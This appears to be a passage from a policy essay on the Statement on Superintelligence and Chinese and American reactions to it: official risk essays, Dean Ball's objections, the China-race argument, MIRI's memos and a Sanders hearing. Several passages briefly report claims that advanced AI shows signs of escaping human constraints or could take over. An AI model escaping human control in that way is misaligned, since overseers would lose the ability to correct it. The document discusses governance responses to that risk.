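These objections are partly reasonable, but they make the September reaction a poor test of how Beijing would respond to the Statement. Amodei combined a slowdown with measures aimed at China, and he runs a company that would gain from them. The Statement contains no export controls, comes from a non-profit and would apply equally to American and Chinese companies. Still, The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) quotes Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia describing AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for Beijing. If he is right, Chinese leaders would be reluctant to accept any prohibition designed abroad. According to the same report, Beijing was releasing its own updated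 risk framework.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on the dangers of AI the day after Amodei's came out. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that he listed six principal risks, including threats to the security of the political regime. His top concern was possible damage to social stability from deepfakes and influence operations, followed by cyberattacks (Thorbecke, *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*, 2026). He did not mention human extinction, but he wanted a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling AI risks to be set up quickly (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

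Some in Chinese industry doubted that the American warnings applied to them yet. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Eric Xu, rotating chairman of Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face such risks. He suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up.

### November: "intelligence explosion" and joint guardrails

In a mid-November *Qiushi* essay on global AI governance, Qing Yuan went further than Chen had, writing that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and could even threaten human survival. The journal's website repeated the passage on 27 November in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a digest of the essay.

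jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, collected reactions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. There are reasons for caution, though. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve AI rapidly improving itself. The essay may also express the journal's own view and not a change of policy. In the digest, the passage is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and the next complaint is that rich countries control most AI resources. Qing Yuan did not call for slowing down.

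Xi met President Donald Trump at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, added that they had agreed people should stay involved in military decisions. China's short official record of the meeting adds little. An agreement on military decisions would be useful but would not restrict the development of superintelligence.

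No official or analyst in these accounts links any of the year's policy moves to the Statement. The state's interest in loss of control began earlier, and the events of 2026 gave it stronger reasons to act. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, an AFP report, attributes the change of mood mainly to the hacking ability of the latest models. In her contribution to DigiChina, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, mentions a different open letter, the 2025 Call for AI Red Lines, whose signatories wanted the United Nations to set binding limits. She argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China's leaders have more reason to show people like these signatories that they share their concerns, but she leaves open whether the leaders will act on those concerns.

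## How was it received abroad, and does it answer the objection that China would not stop?

Foreign reporters focused mostly on the unlikely mix of celebrities, American politicians and famous scientists. An AFP report in The Jakarta Post (2025) opened with Prince Harry, the businessman Richard Branson and Steve Bannon. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) ran photographs of Harry, Bannon and the rapper will.i.am, and CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* began with Harry and his wife Meghan. FLI's press release, a likely source for reporters, contained no Chinese names.

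Asia Business Daily was an exception. It discussed Yao's and Zhang Ya-Qin's signatures in the context of growing competition between the United States and China after DeepSeek's success. It also repeated Max Tegmark's remark to the *Financial Times* that more people now think the greatest threat may come from machines rather than from other companies or countries. The signatures of two eminent Chinese scientists are better evidence for that remark than another American celebrity's would be.

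Asia Times published an essay by Jan Krikke, a former Japan correspondent, who described the signatories as "mostly Western" and contrasted their fears with China's "confidence in human stewardship". He mentioned no Chinese signatory. His description is probably right for the prominent names, since only three of the hundreds are known to be Chinese. The contrast is much weaker, because Yao and Zeng Yi have both told audiences in China that AI could wipe out humanity, and Chinese technology media also take Western warnings seriously. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) cites AI Era, an influential account on the messaging service WeChat, which published an earnest and accurate summary of an essay on AI risk by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

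Krikke's argument is better supported when it concerns Chinese officials, whose idea of control is broader, as Arcesati noted in DigiChina's forum. But Krikke presents this as a difference between civilisations, even though Chinese scientists and officials also differ on it.

### Objections to the text

Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated the Statement with Tegmark in late 2025. He called the ideas of a ban and of superintelligence "quite nebulous" (The Cognitive Revolution transcript, *Superintelligence*). He argued that a ban would need a law, and that the law would have to define superintelligence. He imagined a system that had largely solved mathematics, reasoned about law better than any person and sped up AI research. He expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it would not necessarily be dangerous, but said that many plausible definitions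 of superintelligence would make it illegal.

Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Drug regulators require manufacturers to show independent experts that a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms, without listing every birth defect it must not cause. Tegmark wanted AI developers to face a similar test, including evidence that they could control a very powerful system. Ball answered that this would be a licensing regime and not a ban. He was right, although such a regime is close to Stuart Russell's reading of the Statement. Tegmark's version also has no clear place for the Statement's condition of public support. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had signed the Statement but conceded that the comparison with drug regulation supported Ball's point that the text would be hard to turn into policy.

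A bill in the US Congress later gave Ball's warning some support. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines it to include any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks. That is a much lower bar than the Statement's, which is outperforming all humans at essentially everything. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. Legislators could use the Statement's narrower definition, but then they might not know that a system qualified until someone had built it.

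Ball's second objection concerned enforcement. He argued that researchers cannot establish whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it. Someone would therefore need permission to do that work, and he thought this would probably be a consortium of governments with a monopoly. Marketing AI Institute quotes him calling this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

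Ball objected more to the Statement's conditions than to the prohibition itself. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that Ball said he would have stayed silent if the text had simply said "we shouldn't do this ever". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, was surprised because he had assumed the conditions were meant to appeal to people like Ball.

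Supporters answered that people can agree on an aim before they have a plan. Tegmark pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. Another blogger, Scott Alexander, asked why the monopoly Ball feared would be worse than doing nothing. These are good reasons to sign a text without an enforcement plan, but somebody still has to write one that would work in China.

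Other critics pointed out who had not signed. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* lists Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI among the absentees. The Future of Life Institute's own comparison showed that only lower-ranking staff at the leading American laboratories had signed. Altman and Amodei had signed the 2023 declaration on extinction risk, so they probably disagreed more with the proposed remedy than with the warning.

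Some industry leaders moved closer to the Statement in July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. Altman said the industry "may have to pace" development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

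None of this is support for a prohibition. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) notes that Amodei stopped short of a blanket ban and was already asking for tighter chip controls against China.

### The argument about China

Tegmark complains that AI lobbyists in Washington can sum up their case against binding rules in one word, "China". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. A prohibition would stop developers in the United States and allied countries.
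2. Chinese developers would continue, because Beijing would either reject the prohibition or accept it and cheat.
3. Those developers would be capable of taking the lead and building superintelligence.
4. The West would be worse off if China built superintelligence first than if everyone kept racing.

If all four are true, a halt in the West gives China the lead and makes the West less safe. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a Washington think tank, used this argument against the Sanders–Casar bill, saying a US ban would "hand China a strategic advantage without eliminating the underlying risks". President Trump put the fourth premise more bluntly: "Whoever wins that race, is probably going to win, period" (quoted in Greminger, 2026, *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*). Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* calls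 the Statement "profoundly naive", partly for ignoring geopolitics.

The objection that China would not stop is strongest against a ban in one country, which the Statement does not specifically call for. Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one, and that the campaign group PauseAI wants a treaty that China would also sign. But a national law like the one Sanders and Casar propose would bind only American developers until other countries followed. Labenz admitted that a unilateral ban has competitive risks that supporters can't easily dismiss.

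Alexander also questions how much China could gain. He starts from a ten-to-one American advantage in computing power and estimates that the concrete demands of safety advocates would change the race by perhaps 1–2%. This is a good answer to people who say that safety testing would make America lose its lead, but it doesn't work as a defense of a unilateral prohibition, because even a large lead disappears if one side stops for long enough.

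Tegmark rejects the fourth premise. He says that people confuse two races. One is for economic, technological and military dominance, which a country can win with AI tools it controls. The other is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control, which he calls a "suicide race". Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who signed the Statement, made a similar distinction in testimony to a House committee. He wanted America to out-compete China commercially and militarily, but said that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived" (Beall, 2025). If they are right, it matters much less which country builds superintelligence first. Even Ball, who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely, said that losing the AI race to China was a bad scenario but not his nightmare.

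The Chinese signatures bear on the second premise. If China's leading AI experts saw no danger, nobody with scientific standing would be urging Beijing to stop, which would be a reason to expect China to continue. The signatures of Yao and the two Zhangs are good evidence that leading experts do see a danger. But the premise is about what the Chinese state and companies would do, and the state could reject a prohibition that its best scientists wanted, or sign one and secretly break it. Zhang Peng's signature is a little more relevant because he runs a developer, though he cannot commit Alibaba or DeepSeek.

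Tegmark thinks Beijing would stop superintelligence for its own reasons, because the Communist Party would never let a company build something that could overthrow it. He supports this with a story he heard from Elon Musk, who said he warned senior Chinese officials in spring 2023 that a superintelligence would end up running China in place of the Party. Tegmark adds that China introduced its first AI regulations within a month or so. The story is second-hand, and China had already regulated recommendation algorithms in 2022.

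The reasoning behind the story is more persuasive, but it holds only if Chinese leaders believe that a company is close to building something uncontrollable. So far, Chinese companies have been free to pursue superintelligence openly. NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* describes Alibaba's "roadmap to artificial superintelligence", which the researcher Afra Wang called "something new" among China's biggest technology companies.

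### Is there room for an agreement?

The research institute MIRI, which wants an international halt to superintelligence development, has published a memo of Chinese statements that it regards as promising, with versions in April, July and October 2026. The April version quotes Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang's warning at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would lead to a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. It also quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, who said in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments".

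Later versions have stronger material. In July, MIRI added Xi Jinping's warning about loss of control. In October, it added a passage from TC260, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI. TC260 had written in September that AI was showing a trend towards "recursive self-improvement", and that the possibility of this process outrunning human control "demands attention and vigilance".

None of the three versions cites the Statement. They quote Yao without mentioning that he signed it, and they do not mention Zhang Ya-Qin or Zhang Peng. MIRI does not explain why. The omission weakens MIRI's case only slightly, because a vice premier's words are better evidence of the government's intentions than a professor's signature. Still, none of the officials in the memos proposes a prohibition. They call for rules, monitoring and cooperation through the United Nations, and China could support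 all of these while its companies tried to build superintelligence.

Optimists also point to an existing agreement. Tristan Harris, a technology campaigner who signed the Statement, recalled that Xi had personally asked for a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command and control at his last meeting with President Biden. This is a precedent for agreeing on a shared danger, but it was relatively easy because neither country had to give up a technology it was racing to build. A prohibition on superintelligence would require both to do so, and each would need a way to verify the other's compliance. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports on a proposal for a "verified slowdown" in which American and Chinese companies would develop more capable systems gradually, perhaps over a decade. Beall also told Congress that a deal with Beijing might be possible if the two countries could verify it.

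Sceptics can reply that the scientists who favour limits do not make policy. Even Yao, whom the Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts among the "key policy entrepreneurs" behind CnAISDA, can only advise. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* is somewhat more hopeful, citing Matt Sheehan's view that a "world of ideas" outside the top leadership helps to inspire and shape Chinese policy. On that view, Yao's opinions could matter over several years, especially if an accident made Chinese leaders look for advice. Even so, his opinions would be poor grounds for trusting China to keep a treaty without inspections.

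### The meeting on Capitol Hill

Before he proposed his bill, Sanders convened a public discussion at the Capitol on 29 April 2026 that included Chinese scientists. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* (2026), Xue Lan and Zeng Yi joined by video link for about 75 minutes with Tegmark and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. Neither Chinese speaker is a known signatory, but Xue chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance.

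All four speakers agreed that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that AI would wipe out humanity was not overstated. Tegmark thought the danger was probably much greater. Zeng said there was no scientific evidence that superintelligence could be kept safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk, and no practical method for doing so. That is close to saying that the Statement's first condition has not been met, although the published accounts do not report him calling for a prohibition.

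Xue called the US–China AI race an "inaccurate narrative", but Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged a real geopolitical rivalry. He proposed "safe zones" where the two countries could work together despite it. According to *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026), from Xue's institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, researchers would jointly develop safety technology and monitor risks, and the two countries would recognise each other's standards. Both countries could do all of this while continuing to build more powerful AI.

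The response in Washington was mostly hostile and began before anyone had spoken. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. Fox News emphasised the speakers' links to the Chinese state, and Particle News reports that Rick Crawford, who chairs the House Intelligence Committee, called Sanders a threat to national security. The audience was mostly congressional staff and progressive activists.

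The speakers' official links bothered Sanders's critics, but those links also made the speakers more useful to talk to. Xue can carry a proposal back to Beijing more easily than an independent academic could, though he is less free to depart from official policy.

Sanders persisted, asking Trump and Xi in *Sanders Statement on Upcoming U.S.-China AI Talks* (11 May) to let leading scientists share technical information and develop "AI redlines". The bill followed in September, and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. By November Bessent himself was describing what Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen about AI. The administration was evidently willing to discuss the risks with Beijing, but it wanted to hold the talks itself, and what it announced did not include a prohibition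 on superintelligence.
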